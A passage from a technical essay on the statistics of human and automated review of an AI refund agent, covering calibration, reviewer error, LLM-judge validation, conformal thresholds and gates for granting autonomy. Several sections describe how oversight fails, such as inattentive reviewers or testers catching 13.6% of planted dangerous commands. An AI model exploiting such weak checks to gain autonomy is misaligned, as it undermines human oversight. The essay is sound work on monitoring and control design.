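A program chooses *a* and *b* to make the recorded verdicts as likely as possible. If every proposal had exactly its band's average score, the best values would be about −0.88 and 1.04, and a raw score of 97% would become 94%. Fitting the curve requires estimating only two numbers, which helps when defects are rare. The top band's 1% defect rate is based on 20 defects, so its 95% interval is about 0.6% to 1.5%.

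The shop then has to test the correction on proposals it didn't use for fitting, preferably later ones. A common measure is expected calibration error, the average gap between score and accuracy, weighted by the number of proposals in each band. For the raw scores above, it is 2.5 percentage points. If the corrected scores do little better than the raw ones on new proposals, the curve has probably fitted chance patterns or the agent's work has changed.

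A correction can be right on average and still wrong for a particular kind of case, such as express orders. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) treats the biases of automated judges as errors of this kind. For example, a judge that favours answers from its own model family is overconfident about that group of answers. The method adjusts the judge's confidence for many groups at once. The shop can do a basic version of this with a separate table for each common type of claim, as long as each type has enough defects to count.

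Good calibration doesn't make a score useful by itself. If the agent gave every proposal a score of 95%, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the shop couldn't use the score to decide which proposals to review.

### Choosing which proposals skip review

The bands show what the shop gives up at each possible threshold. Reviewers in the running example catch 60% of defects, so some defects get through even when staff review everything. The last column assumes the same catch rate in every band.

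| Proposals that skip review | Share of queue | Defective among them | Defects that get through, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 80 |
| Score of 99% or more | 50% | 1.0% | 92 |
| Score of 97% or more | 75% | 2.0% | 116 |
| Score of 93% or more | 90% | 3.3% | 152 |
| All | 100% | 5.0% | 200 |

The shop could halve its reviewing and let through only 12 more defects in 4,000 proposals, which is worthwhile unless those 12 are unusually expensive.

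A shop that can accept 2% defects among unreviewed proposals might set the threshold at 97%. But the average hides the proposals just above the threshold, and those scoring 97% to 99% are defective 4% of the time. It is better to ask whether reviewing one more proposal is worth the cost. If *V* is the cost of a review, *H* is the harm from a defect and *c* is the catch rate, review is worthwhile when the chance of a defect is above

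*V* / (*c* × *H*)

If a review costs $1 and a defect costs $50, the break-even point is 1 / (0.6 × 50), or 3.3%. On the fitted curve, this corresponds to a raw score of about 98.3%, and the shop should review everything below that score. Wrongly rejected proposals also cost something, which raises the break-even point slightly. *H* is higher for large refunds, so their score threshold should be higher too.

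### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

So far every verdict has been correct. With real reviewers, the observed rejection rate *r* follows the formula given earlier:

*r* = *c* × *d* + *f* × (1 − *d*)

Here *d* is the defect rate and *f* is the false-rejection rate. In the running example, with *c* at 60%, *f* at 3% and *d* at 5%, *r* is 5.85%. Collecting the terms in *d* gives *r* − *f* = (*c* − *f*) × *d*, and therefore

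*d* = (*r* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

For the refund agent, that is (0.0585 − 0.03) / (0.60 − 0.03) = 0.0285 / 0.57, which recovers the 5%. Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

The same errors distort the calibration table. Reviewers would reject 3.6% of proposals in the top band, although only 1% are defective, and 14.4% in the bottom band, although 20% are defective. Calibrating on raw verdicts therefore makes the agent's best proposals look worse than they are and its worst ones look better.

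Applying the formula to each band fixes this only if reviewers are equally accurate in every band, as Choi and colleagues assume in their version of the correction. That assumption would fail if reviewers could see the score and checked high-scoring proposals less carefully, so it is more plausible when the score is hidden during review.

The correction depends on accurate estimates of the catch rate *c* and the false-rejection rate *f*. If the true catch rate were 50%, the same rejection rate would imply a defect rate of 6.1%, and at 70% it would imply 4.3%. The false-rejection rate matters more because most proposals are sound. If it were 2%, the implied defect rate would be 6.6%, and at 4% it would be 3.3%.

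If the shop estimates the catch rate from *n*₁ defective proposals, the false-rejection rate from *n*₀ sound ones and the rejection rate from *N* reviewed ones, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 / (*c* − *f*) × √[ *r*(1 − *r*) / *N* + *d*² × *c*(1 − *c*) / *n*₁ + (1 − *d*)² × *f*(1 − *f*) / *n*₀ ]

With 10,000 reviewed proposals, this gives:

| How the shop handles reviewers' errors | 95% interval for the defect rate |
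|---|---|
| Ignores them and uses the raw rejection rate | 5.4% to 6.3% |
| Knows both error rates exactly | 4.2% to 5.8% |
| Estimates the catch rate from 93 seeded errors, and knows the false-rejection rate exactly | 3.8% to 6.2% |
| Also estimates the false-rejection rate, from 1,120 sound proposals | 3.0% to 7.0% |

The raw rate has the narrowest interval, and it is the only interval that excludes the correct value. Reviewing more proposals would barely narrow the interval in the last row, because even an unlimited number would leave a margin of 1.9 points. The shop would do better to spend the time confirming additional sound proposals.

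### What the shop can't learn from unreviewed cases

Once high-scoring proposals skip review, they stop producing labels. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, or verification bias when the labels come from checking test results. The defect rate among these proposals could rise from 1% to 5% after a change in the refund rules, and the review log would look the same.

Suppose the shop reviews only the 2,000 proposals that score below 99%, and finds all 180 defects among them. Without any evidence about the other 2,000, the defect rate across all 4,000 could be anywhere from 4.5% (if all of the unreviewed proposals are sound) to 54.5% (if none are). The shop's older figures make the high end very unlikely, but they describe an earlier period and perhaps an earlier agent.

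*MARGIN* (2026) presents a method that keeps updating the confidence scores of several models as they work. In one test, the method received outcomes only for the model it had chosen for each problem. Its calibration error was about 30 to 34 percentage points higher than with full feedback, because it could rarely update its estimates for the models it seldom chose. The experiment didn't test a remedy.

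Checking only the cases that a system flags is no safer. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes an AI label that was about 95% precise, so nearly every case the AI flagged deserved the label. A statistical analysis that used the label still underestimated an effect by nearly 40% because of the cases the AI had failed to flag.

As with the large and small claims earlier, the shop can correct for this by reviewing a random share of every band and weighting each result by the inverse of its logged selection probability. Suppose it reviews a tenth of the top band, a fifth of the next and everything below, and assume for simplicity that these reviews are accurate.

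| Score | Proposals | Chance of review | Reviewed | Defects found | Weight | Estimated defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% or more | 2,000 | 10% | 200 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 97% to 99% | 1,000 | 20% | 200 | 8 | 5 | 40 |
| 93% to 97% | 600 | 100% | 600 | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| Below 93% | 400 | 100% | 400 | 80 | 1 | 80 |

The raw log contains 150 defects in 1,400 reviews, or 10.7%. The weighted total is 200 in 4,000, the correct 5%. The margin of error is about 0.9 percentage points, roughly the same as for 1,400 proposals chosen at random from the whole queue. But a random sample would contain only about 70 defects for staff to correct, instead of 150.

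This works even if the score is uncalibrated, because the shop uses it only to sort proposals into bands. Choi and colleagues tested the approach on 8,000 exam questions, of which they knew GPT-5.5 had answered 80.5% correctly. Over 5,000 repeated samples, the weighted estimates had almost no bias.

The error depended heavily on how the labels were divided among the score bands. With 200 labels, the typical error was 2.5 percentage points when each band got labels in proportion to its size, and 4.6 when every band got the same number. By the standard formula, simple random sampling would have an error of about 2.8 points, so equal allocation was worse than ignoring the scores. Most of GPT-5.5's answers were in a few bands, so equal allocation put too many labels in nearly empty ones.

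The most precise allocation gives each band a share proportional to

(its share of the queue) × √(*d* × (1 − *d*))

where *d* is the band's own defect rate. Out of 400 reviews, the refund agent's four bands would get 108, 107, 98 and 87. Nearly equal numbers are the right choice here, because the smaller bands have many more defects. The shop doesn't know these defect rates in advance, so Choi and colleagues suggest taking a small pilot sample from each band first.

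### Two tests for an automated judge

An automated judge can score every proposal, including those no person reviews, but its average verdict has the same bias as a human reviewer's. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. That judge would pass 87% of the answers from an agent that is right 95% of the time, and 60% of the answers from one that is right half the time.

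Before an automated judge can imitate human verdicts, the humans need to agree on what they are judging, so Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) apply two tests in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*. First, two experts independently label the same cases using written standards, and their Krippendorff's alpha should reach 0.67. Second, after a senior expert settles the disagreements, the judge has to reproduce the settled labels with an F1 above 0.70 on cases not used to develop it.

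They tried this on AI answers to questions about news and politics, with roughly 100 to 160 test cases for each standard.

| Standard | Experts' alpha (95% interval) | Judge's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source, six categories | 0.83 (0.76 to 0.89) | 0.81 |
| Source is state-controlled | 0.69 (0.52 to 0.83) | 0.97 |
| Answer is politically neutral | 0.72 (0.60 to 0.83) | 0.86 |
| Direction of political lean | 0.65 (0.51 to 0.78) | 0.79 |

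Political lean narrowly failed the first test, although the judge passed the second. Only source type has an interval entirely above 0.67, so the other two passes could be due to chance. A high F1 can't make up for a weak first result, because it measures agreement with labels that a different pair of experts might not have produced. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that another equally qualified panel might set different targets.

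They also compared their judge of source quality with judges that two AI coding agents built from a short task description. On spotting bad sources, their judge's kappa with the experts was 0.79, against 0.03 and 0.30 for the agents' judges. They attribute the gap to expert reasoning, but the agents also had no expert labels and only one chance to revise, either of which could explain much of it. Their judge was far less reliable on whole answers, where the correlation between its sourcing scores and the experts' was only 0.37.

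Project Kaleidoscope, the Singapore government tool, uses a lower threshold for accepting judges. Tan and colleagues accept a judge if its macro F1 against human labels is above 0.5, and the accepted judges then decide by majority vote. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each possible label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

For the refund agent, a gate of 0.5 would be much too low. A judge that rejected a random 5% of proposals would have an F1 of 0.95 on sound proposals and 0.05 on defective ones, so its macro F1 would be exactly 0.5. That judge would pass the gate about half the time on a small set of labels. A judge as good as the shop's reviewers would score about 0.76. Tan and colleagues describe the gate as a local quality check with no guarantee of correctness, and advise teams to choose a threshold that suits the application.

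In their experiments, the judges' agreement with human labels varied widely by criterion. Two people labelled 108 question-and-answer pairs from four AI systems on 14 criteria. When judges scored several criteria at once, the best judge's kappa with the human labels was 0.82 for bias, 0.65 for clarity and only 0.17 for coherence. Judges that scored a single criterion did slightly better on the two criteria the team tried, with kappa rising from 0.49 to 0.56 for empathy and from 0.34 to 0.38 for verbosity. A change of model may explain part of these gains.

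The human labels also limited how well the judges could score. The two annotators had a kappa of only 0.32 with each other on whether an answer was specific enough, and the best judge reached 0.37 with them. On structure, the annotators' kappa was 0.67 and the best judge's was 0.55. When a judge scores low, a team should therefore check its rubric before replacing the judge, which requires at least two people to label the same cases. In the tool's three-week pilot, eight users in four teams reviewed only about 40 outputs, too few for validation.

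Review decisions can also mislead a judge that receives them as examples. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept the answers fixed and changed only the balance of "yes" and "no" among the examples in a judge's instructions. When most examples were acceptances, the judge accepted far too many answers, and the measured accuracy of the system under test rose by up to 26.8 percentage points. Mostly rejected examples did not cause comparable harm. An organization that approves about 94% of proposals could easily introduce this bias, since a small random sample of its past decisions would be almost all approvals. Using equal numbers of approvals and rejections removed the inflation, but the judge remained unreliable on individual cases.

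### Correcting a judge with a small set of human labels

Suppose the shop's judge rejects 80% of defective proposals and 4% of sound ones. Over 10,000 proposals, it rejects 7.8%. Suppose the shop also has correct human labels for a separate random sample of 1,000 proposals. By chance, 56 of the 1,000 (5.6%) are defective, compared with a true rate of 5%. The judge rejects 84 of the 1,000 (8.4%).

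Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, uses the labelled sample to measure the judge's average error and subtracts it from the judge's result on the large set:

7.8% − (8.4% − 5.6%) = 5.0%

The judge rejected more in the labelled sample than in the large set, which suggests the sample contained more defects than usual. The method adjusts for that. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, show that the method's estimate is unbiased however poor the judge is, provided the labelled cases are a random sample, because the average of (judge − human) in the sample equals the judge's bias in expectation.

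An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. A refined version adds a weight λ that controls how much the estimate relies on the judge:

(human rate in sample) + λ × (judge's rate in large set − judge's rate in sample)

With λ at 1 this is the original method, and with λ at 0 it ignores the judge. The best value depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human ones. Here it is about 0.46, which gives an estimate of 5.3%. The formulas in Chen and colleagues' paper give these margins of error for the refund example:

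| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| 1,000 human labels alone | 1.35 points |
| Judge, corrected by its catch and false-rejection rates | 1.85 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 1.45 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 0.46 | 1.09 points |

The weighted version is as precise as about 1,500 human labels. The other two corrections are worse than not using the judge, even though the judge is fairly good, because its false rejections add noise. At a 5% defect rate, there are almost as many false rejections as defects.

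Choi and colleagues found the same problem when they corrected judges by their error rates. They had each of eight models judge the other seven on text questions. The judge would have reduced the number of human labels needed in only 6 of the 56 pairings, and in none of the pairings on questions with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, but using it would have required about four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. Since GPT-5.5 was right about 81% of the time, a judge that accepted everything would have been nearly as accurate. These results are evidence against this correction more than against judges in general, because Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the correction in large samples with any imperfect judge that does better than chance.

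Combining a judge's verdicts with human labels helps less when labels are scarce. Chen and colleagues tested the methods on people's choices between answers from Claude Opus 4 and each of three other models, with 414 to 494 comparisons per pair and human labels for a tenth of them. The two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, were so biased that 90% intervals based on their raw verdicts never contained the true win rate in three of the six combinations of judge and model pair. The weighted version's intervals contained it about 90% of the time and were 27 to 30 points wide. By the standard formula, the 41 to 49 human labels alone would have given intervals about 24 to 26 points wide, so using these judges did not improve precision.

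*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites similar findings and sets a minimum of 15 human labels. That may be enough when outcomes split evenly, but a sample of 15 refund proposals would contain no defects nearly half the time.

Errors in the human labels also carry over into the estimate. If the shop used ordinary review verdicts, the estimate would converge to 5.85%, not 5%, however many proposals the judge scored. The labelled sample should therefore come from blind review, with a senior reviewer settling doubtful cases.

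### What conformal risk control guarantees

A threshold that looks safe on past proposals may have been lucky. Conformal risk control is a family of methods that choose the threshold with a margin for luck. They don't require the score to be calibrated or the model to be accurate. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, give a simple version for deciding when to accept an automated judge's verdict, and it works the same way for refunds that skip review. If α is the highest acceptable defect rate, the shop picks the lowest score threshold at which, among the labelled proposals above it,

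(number defective) − α × (number of proposals) ≤ −1

With an α of 2% and the 4,000 labelled proposals from the first table, the left side for scores of 99% or more is 20 − 0.02 × 2,000 = −20, which passes. For scores of 97% or more, it is 60 − 0.02 × 3,000 = 0, which fails even though exactly 2% of those proposals are defective. It would pass with one fewer defect. The −1 allows for the possibility that the next proposal is defective.

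The guarantee is that at most 2% of the proposals that skip review will be defective, on average over repeated draws of the labelled cases and new ones. It holds only if new cases come from the same mix as the labelled ones. The rate may still exceed 2% for this particular set of labels, or for express orders considered separately.

Some methods offer a stronger guarantee, but with a higher error limit. In *IntroConformal*, Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas (2026) filter false claims out of AI descriptions of images. They wanted an error limit that would hold for 90% of the labelled sets they might have drawn. With 400 labelled examples and up to 20,000 candidate thresholds, they aimed for a 10% error rate but could guarantee only that it would be at most 17%.

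In Badshah and colleagues' main experiments, the error rate among accepted verdicts stayed at or just under the 10% target. The method accepted 98% of one judge's verdicts on an easy benchmark, but only 25% of a weaker judge's verdicts on a harder one. On a set of difficult reasoning questions, it accepted 2% of the weaker judge's verdicts. A poor confidence score therefore doesn't break the error-rate guarantee, but it can leave almost every verdict for people to review.

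Wrong labels change the guarantee because it applies to the error rate measured against those labels. Random mistakes usually make the method too cautious. When Badshah and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels, the share of verdicts accepted from one large judge fell from 55% to 15%, and the true error rate fell from 10% to 5%. When Atabuzzaman and colleagues flipped 15% of labels, the share of answers their system withheld in full rose from 25% to 77%. For the refund agent, reviewers who falsely reject 3% of sound proposals would make even the top band look 3.6% defective, so nothing would pass a 2% limit.

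Missed defects have the opposite effect. Suppose reviewers never reject a sound proposal but catch only 60% of defects. Among the 3,600 proposals that score 93% or more, they would record about 72 of the 120 defects, for a recorded defect rate of exactly 2%. If they happened to record 71, the method would let all 3,600 skip review, even though 3.3% of them have defects.

Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, found both effects in a related method that produces a set of possible answers and aims to include the right one 90% of the time. With labels from a single annotator who was wrong on about 5% of images, the sets included the right answer 93% of the time. But when the researchers changed labels from the rarest category to the most common one, the rate fell below 90%. They compare this to doctors labeling a rare abnormal scan as normal.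 The most likely mistake in a refund queue is of the same kind, so the robustness in the paper's title may not extend to it.

If the shop knows its reviewers' error rates, it can correct the rates it calculates from their labels before choosing a threshold. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) makes this correction for random errors at a known rate. Uncertainty about the error rates weakens the threshold's guarantee, so settled labels from blind review are safer where the shop can get them.

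The guarantee also no longer holds when the agent changes. Atabuzzaman and colleagues note that further training or a new model version requires a new calibration. A team that trains its agent on last month's edits therefore needs to check last month's threshold before reusing it, with new labels from every score band, including the proposals that now skip review.

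## How much reviewed evidence justifies less review?

A confidence threshold lets individual proposals skip review, while passing a promotion gate removes review from a whole type of task, such as small claims for damaged goods. The evidence for promotion therefore has to show how often the agent would get that type of task wrong if nobody checked its work.

### A promotion gate in full

The Digital Apprentice framework, which Weber and Taneja proposed in June 2026, includes a gate with every step written out. The agent has a separate tier for each skill:

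| Tier | What the agent does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Observe only | Watches people work | Guides what it infers |
| Sandbox | Writes isolated drafts | Reviews every draft |
| Draft | Proposes outputs for execution | Approves each one before it takes effect |
| Autonomous | Acts alone, under monitoring | Steps in for exceptions |

The first step up requires only a person's authorisation after an observation period. For later steps, the software divides the skill's outputs into windows of equal size and calculates the correction rate in each, which is the share of outputs that needed a human correction. Promotion requires all of the following:

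- The correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier.
- It is also at or below a fixed limit.
- If the organisation has a validated automated judge, a set share of the outputs in the window must score above a set threshold.
- A person explicitly authorises the promotion.

The software demotes a skill without waiting for anyone's approval when the correction rate exceeds a second limit or the cases look too unfamiliar. To move the skill back up, the agent has to pass the whole gate again and get a new authorisation.

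Weber and Taneja give no values for the window size or the limits, and their pilot didn't test the gate. The pilot used 40 to 60 prompts per condition, with one model writing answers and another scoring them on six qualities. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 once the system had structured material on a professional's methods. It fell to 0.930 on unfamiliar topics and recovered after a change of technique. Weber and Taneja report no promotions, confidence intervals or checks of agreement between raters.

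The improvement condition is a weak test. Suppose each window holds 100 refunds and the underlying correction rate stays at 5.85%. The latest window will have fewer corrections than the one three windows back about 44% of the time, by chance. An agent that never needs correcting can't pass, because its correction count can't fall below zero.

An agent can also meet both correction-rate conditions because its reviewers have become inattentive. Suppose the agent's defect rate stays at 5%, but the reviewers' catch rate falls from 60% to 30% and their false-rejection rate from 3% to 1%. The correction rate drops from 5.85% to 2.45%, which looks like improvement and would pass a 3% limit. Weber and Taneja warn about this and recommend periodic seeded errors, but their promotion formula doesn't include the results. The shop could also require a minimum catch rate.

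*The Agentic Company OS* (2026) describes a similar scheme where only a person can raise a skill's level, but software can lower it after a severe failure. Refunds above a set amount always need approval, however good the skill's record is. The paper does not settle how else results should change a skill's level.

### How long a clean run has to be

Assume for now that reviewers catch every defect and never reject a sound proposal. If the agent's defect rate is *d*, the chance of *N* clean approvals in a row is (1 − *d*)^*N*. When that chance is 5% or less, an agent that bad would rarely produce such a run, so the shop can rule out *d* at 95% confidence. The number of approvals needed is

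*N* = log 0.05 / log(1 − *d*), rounded up

Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, derive promotion thresholds from this formula. The last column below shows how often a good agent, with a 1% defect rate, would pass on the first attempt.

| Defect rate to rule out | Clean approvals needed | Chance that a 1% agent passes first time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 75% |
| 5% | 59 | 55% |
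| 2% | 149 | 22% |

Taneja and Weber describe ten clean approvals as a common rule. With *N* at 10, the formula gives a defect rate of 25.9%, so ten approvals can't rule out an agent that gets a quarter of its refunds wrong. Such an agent has about a 5.6% chance of getting ten in a row right.

The 25.9% bound is the highest defect rate the agent could have without ten clean approvals being a very unusual result. It isn't the chance that the eleventh refund is wrong. If every defect rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely before the reviews, that chance is 1 in 12, or 8.3%.

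### What happens after a defect

Under the rule that Taneja and Weber analyse, a single rejection resets the count to zero. They calculate that an agent with a 5% defect rate needs 392 reviews on average to get 59 clean approvals in a row, and they treat this as the amount of review needed for promotion. But the rule should prevent an agent with a 5% defect rate from being promoted. In a shop with 300 refunds a week, that agent would pass in less than two weeks on average. Even an agent with a 10% defect rate would eventually pass, after about 5,000 refunds on average. This happens because the rule allows unlimited attempts, while the 95% confidence applies to only one.

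The shop can avoid this by fixing the number of cases in advance and allowing a few defects. Finding at most three defects in 153 cases rules out a 5% defect rate as firmly as finding none in 59. An agent with a 1% defect rate would pass the 153-case test 93% of the time, compared with 55% for the 59-case test.

A Bayesian running estimate also keeps the history. The shop starts by assuming how likely each defect rate is, updates those probabilities after every verdict, and promotes the agent once there is less than a 5% chance that its defect rate is above 5%. If every rate was equally likely at the start, this takes 58 clean cases, or 152 cases if three have defects. A fixed sample requires almost the same number of cases, but with a running estimate, each defect lengthens the test without erasing earlier results.

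Suppose the agent gets 140 refunds right, then one wrong, then ten more right. Under the reset rule, it needs another 49 clean approvals. Under the running estimate, the probability that its defect rate exceeds 5% is already only 0.4%. The estimate is also better at screening out bad agents, since one with a 10% defect rate has less than a 1% chance of ever passing. An agent with a defect rate of exactly 5% could still pass eventually if the shop checked the estimate after every refund, so the shop should limit the number of checks.

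Taneja and Weber prefer the reset rule because an auditor can verify it by counting. A running estimate also depends on its starting assumption. If the shop's starting assumption counts as 50 clean cases, the agent needs only eight real ones to qualify for less review. For the refund agent, I would still choose a fixed sample or a running estimate that starts without that credit, because the reset rule discards useful evidence and gives bad agents unlimited chances to pass.

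### When reviewers miss defects

If the defect rate is *d* and reviewers catch a share *c* of defects, each proposal has a *c* × *d* chance of ending the clean run, instead of *d*. With a 5% defect rate and a 60% catch rate, that chance is 3%, so the shop needs 99 clean approvals (log 0.05 / log 0.97, rounded up) instead of 59.

| Defect rate to rule out | All defects caught | 60% caught | 30% caught | 13.6% caught |
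|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 49 | 99 | 219 |
| 5% | 59 | 99 | 199 | 440 |
| 2% | 149 | 249 | 498 | 1,100 |

If reviewers catch no bad proposals, no number of approvals is enough. The table still assumes that reviewers never reject a sound proposal, since doing so would end a run of approvals that should have continued.

The last column comes from a study of 1,053 paid testers using Anthropic's coding agent, reported in the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Each tester saw one planted dangerous command among the agent's requests for permission, and only 143 (13.6%) blocked it. The catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't protecting their own systems, and Anthropic was making the case for an automated check, so refund staff might do considerably better. But the result makes it hard to justify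 assuming a high catch rate without measuring it.

If the shop estimated its 60% catch rate from 93 seeded errors, the true rate could easily be 50%. The shop should use that lower rate, which means it would need 119 clean approvals to rule out a 5% defect rate.

The deployment test for business agents in *READY or Not* (2026) requires the lower end of a 95% interval for the success rate on new cases to reach a target. That rate covers both the cases the agent handles and those sent to people, and the researchers have to assume how often people succeed. They tried assumptions from 80% to 100% and concluded that the assumed rate, not the agent's ability, determined which targets could be met. An optimistic assumption could also allow a looser confidence threshold that then failed on new cases.

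### Results with and without review

If 5% of the agent's proposals are defective and reviewers catch 60% of those, 2% of proposals still go out wrong. A shop that judges the agent by complaints and payment disputes sees only the effects of that 2%, although 5% would go out wrong without review.

Taneja and Weber consider this the more serious problem with their formula. The log covers outputs under review, but the decision is about outputs without review, and they know of no way to close that gap from the log alone. The shop's seeded errors can narrow the gap.

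Blind review tests the defect rate more directly. If reviewers judge 59 randomly chosen proposals blind, a senior reviewer settles the doubtful cases, and no defects are found, the shop can rule out a 5% defect rate. It doesn't need to know the catch rate in the ordinary queue, but the blind verdicts have to be right. At three minutes a case, the first reviews take about three hours. If ordinary review catches 13.6% of defects, the same conclusion would take 440 ordinary approvals.

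Some effects of review are harder to correct for. In the Digital Apprentice, recent corrections steer the agent's new outputs within hours. When review ends, most of those corrections stop, so the agent may get worse without any change to the model. Customers may also behave differently if they learn that small damage claims are approved automatically.

The log can also hide the reviewer's help. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the example of a person who approves every database query, but only after correcting its time window or target. The approval rate is 100%, yet the agent would repeat the error if left alone. Leaving out rejected, abandoned or timed-out proposals causes a similar bias. An approval should therefore count as clean only if a person judged the original proposal right and changed nothing of substance.

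Review can also be weaker than the organisation's policy implies. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if approvals are a formality, the agent already has more autonomy than its official level allows.

### Related cases

The formula treats every approval as independent evidence, but refunds often share a cause. If 59 customers return mugs from the same damaged shipment, the agent may have made one correct judgement and repeated it 58 times.

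A standard approximation estimates the equivalent number of independent cases by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the group size and *r* is the correlation between results in the same group. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, 59 approvals are equivalent to about 20 independent ones, which are enough to rule out a defect rate of 14% but not the 5% that 59 independent approvals would rule out.

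*APort Vault* (2026), a test of payment controls for AI agents, is an extreme example of this problem. A single session produced 47.9% of the outcomes at levels 2 to 4, so an interval that treated every outcome as independent would have been far too narrow. The shop can count each customer or shipment once, or resample whole groups as described earlier for agreement.

A clean run may also omit the cases that matter. Express orders make up 2% of the shop's queue, so a random run of 59 refunds has a 30% chance of containing none. If the agent gets the express surcharge wrong every time, a clean run might mean only that it included no express orders. The shop should either require enough express orders in the sample or keep reviewing them.

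### Many tasks and a budget for failures

Jarmak argues that evidence doesn't transfer between types of action, so hundreds of clean service restarts aren't evidence that an agent can safely replace passwords. The shop therefore needs separate evidence for damaged goods, late deliveries and refusals.

The more tests an agent takes, the more likely it is to pass at least one by luck. Suppose the shop tests 12 claim types separately, and the agent has a 5% defect rate on each. If each test has about a 5% chance of wrongly promoting the agent, the chance of at least one wrong promotion is about 46%. Dividing the 5% error allowance among the 12 tests reduces that chance to at most 5%, but raises the number of clean approvals needed for each type from 59 to 107. For 100 tasks with defect rates right at their limits, Taneja and Weber calculate a 99.4% chance of at least one wrong promotion. The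 risk is lower if the agent's defect rates are well below the limits on most tasks.

A low defect rate can still produce many defects. At 0.5%, 1,000 unreviewed refunds contain five wrong ones on average, with a 99.3% chance of at least one. So it makes sense to start from the number of wrong refunds the shop can accept. If that is an average of ten in a quarter with 1,000 unreviewed claims, the limit is a 1% defect rate. Ruling out a higher rate with 95% confidence takes 299 approvals with no rejections if reviewers catch every error, and 498 if they catch 60% of errors.

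Even if defects average ten per quarter, many quarters will have more than ten. To keep the chance of exceeding the budget to 5%, the shop needs a defect rate of no more than about 0.62%. Showing that the rate is that low takes about 485 clean approvals, even with perfect reviewers.

Another way to set the limit is by comparing costs. Under the earlier break-even calculation, a claim is worth reviewing only if its chance of being defective is above 3.3%. If reviewers catch 60% of defects, it takes 149 clean approvals to show that a task is below that limit. This method works for ordinary mistakes that the shop can tolerate more than once.

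For rare disasters, the required evidence is usually impractical to collect. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 clean approvals, or almost ten years at 60 cases a week. Jarmak therefore concludes that for some actions, no local record can justify more autonomy, however clean it is. Taneja and Weber would never allow more autonomy for irreversible actions.

### When the agent changes

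Like a confidence threshold, a promotion record needs rechecking when the agent changes. According to Jarmak, that includes a new prompt or new surrounding software as well as a new model. If the refund rules change, the record also needs rechecking for any claim the change covers.

This puts training and promotion in conflict. Suppose the shop gets 60 small damage claims a week and retrains the agent every month on the latest edits. Each version would get about 260 approvals before being replaced. If reviewers catch 60% of defects, a month with no defects found would only rule out a defect rate of 1.9% or more, so the shop could never show that the rate is below 1% this way. Cursor, which can release a new version of its coding agent every five hours, would have far less time to judge each one.

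Some of the old evidence can be reused for a new version. The shop can keep a set of past cases with settled verdicts, exclude them from training, and run each new version on them. If the new version proposes the same refund decision and amount for a case, the old verdict still applies. If it differs on 20 out of 500 cases, staff need to judge only those 20. The shop still needs some new cases, because last year's claims won't include a product that went on sale last week.

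Another approach gives older evidence less weight. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) keeps two running totals, *a* for successes and *b* for failures. Before adding each new result, the software multiplies both totals by γ, a number up to 1. A success then adds 1 to *a*, while a failure adds ω to *b*, where ω is at least 1. The trust score is *a* / (*a* + *b*). With γ at 0.99, a result from 100 cases ago has about 37% of its original weight.

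The shop can't read the score as an accuracy, because if ω is 3, an agent that is right 90% of the time settles at an average score of about 0.75. Fading also shrinks *b* during a clean run. If both totals start at 1 and γ is 0.99, 300 successes bring the score to 0.9995, compared with 0.997 without fading, so fading raises the score even though it discards evidence. Keeping the starting totals outside the fading avoids this, but then even an endless clean run can't establish that the defect rate is below about 3%. Fading is therefore better suited to spotting a decline than to proving a very low defect rate.

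### Testing the 95% rule

Bala Priya C's *When Should a DevOps Agent Act Without Human Approval* suggests that an agent that manages software systems is ready for more autonomy when people approve about 95% of its proposals unchanged. The article applies this rule separately to each type of action and permanently excludes some actions, such as changes to production databases. It also recommends tracking outcomes. These are sensible precautions, but as Jarmak notes, no measurement supports the 95% figure.

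The rule also has no minimum number of cases. If reviewers approve 19 of 20 outputs unchanged, the true rate of rejections and edits could be as high as 21.6% at 95% confidence. With 190 of 200 it could be as high as 8.3%, and with 1,900 of 2,000 about 5.9%. The formula in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) doesn't account for sample size either. An agent that passes 95% of simulated tests is approved, and one that passes 80% to 95% goes to a person for a decision.

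More cases don't fix the dependence on reviewers. If they never reject sound proposals, a 95% approval rate is consistent with these defect rates:

| Reviewers' catch rate | Agent's defect rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5% |
| 60% | 8.3% |
| 30% | 16.7% |
| 13.6% | 36.8% |

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, which would easily satisfy the rule. Most of those requests are probably safe, but given the testers' catch rate, the approvals alone can't establish that.

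The rule can also be too strict. If staff improve the wording of 10% of the refund letters but never change a decision or an amount, the agent fails despite making no substantive mistakes. The 95% figure is useful as a prompt to collect better evidence, but not as the test itself.

### Random audits after promotion

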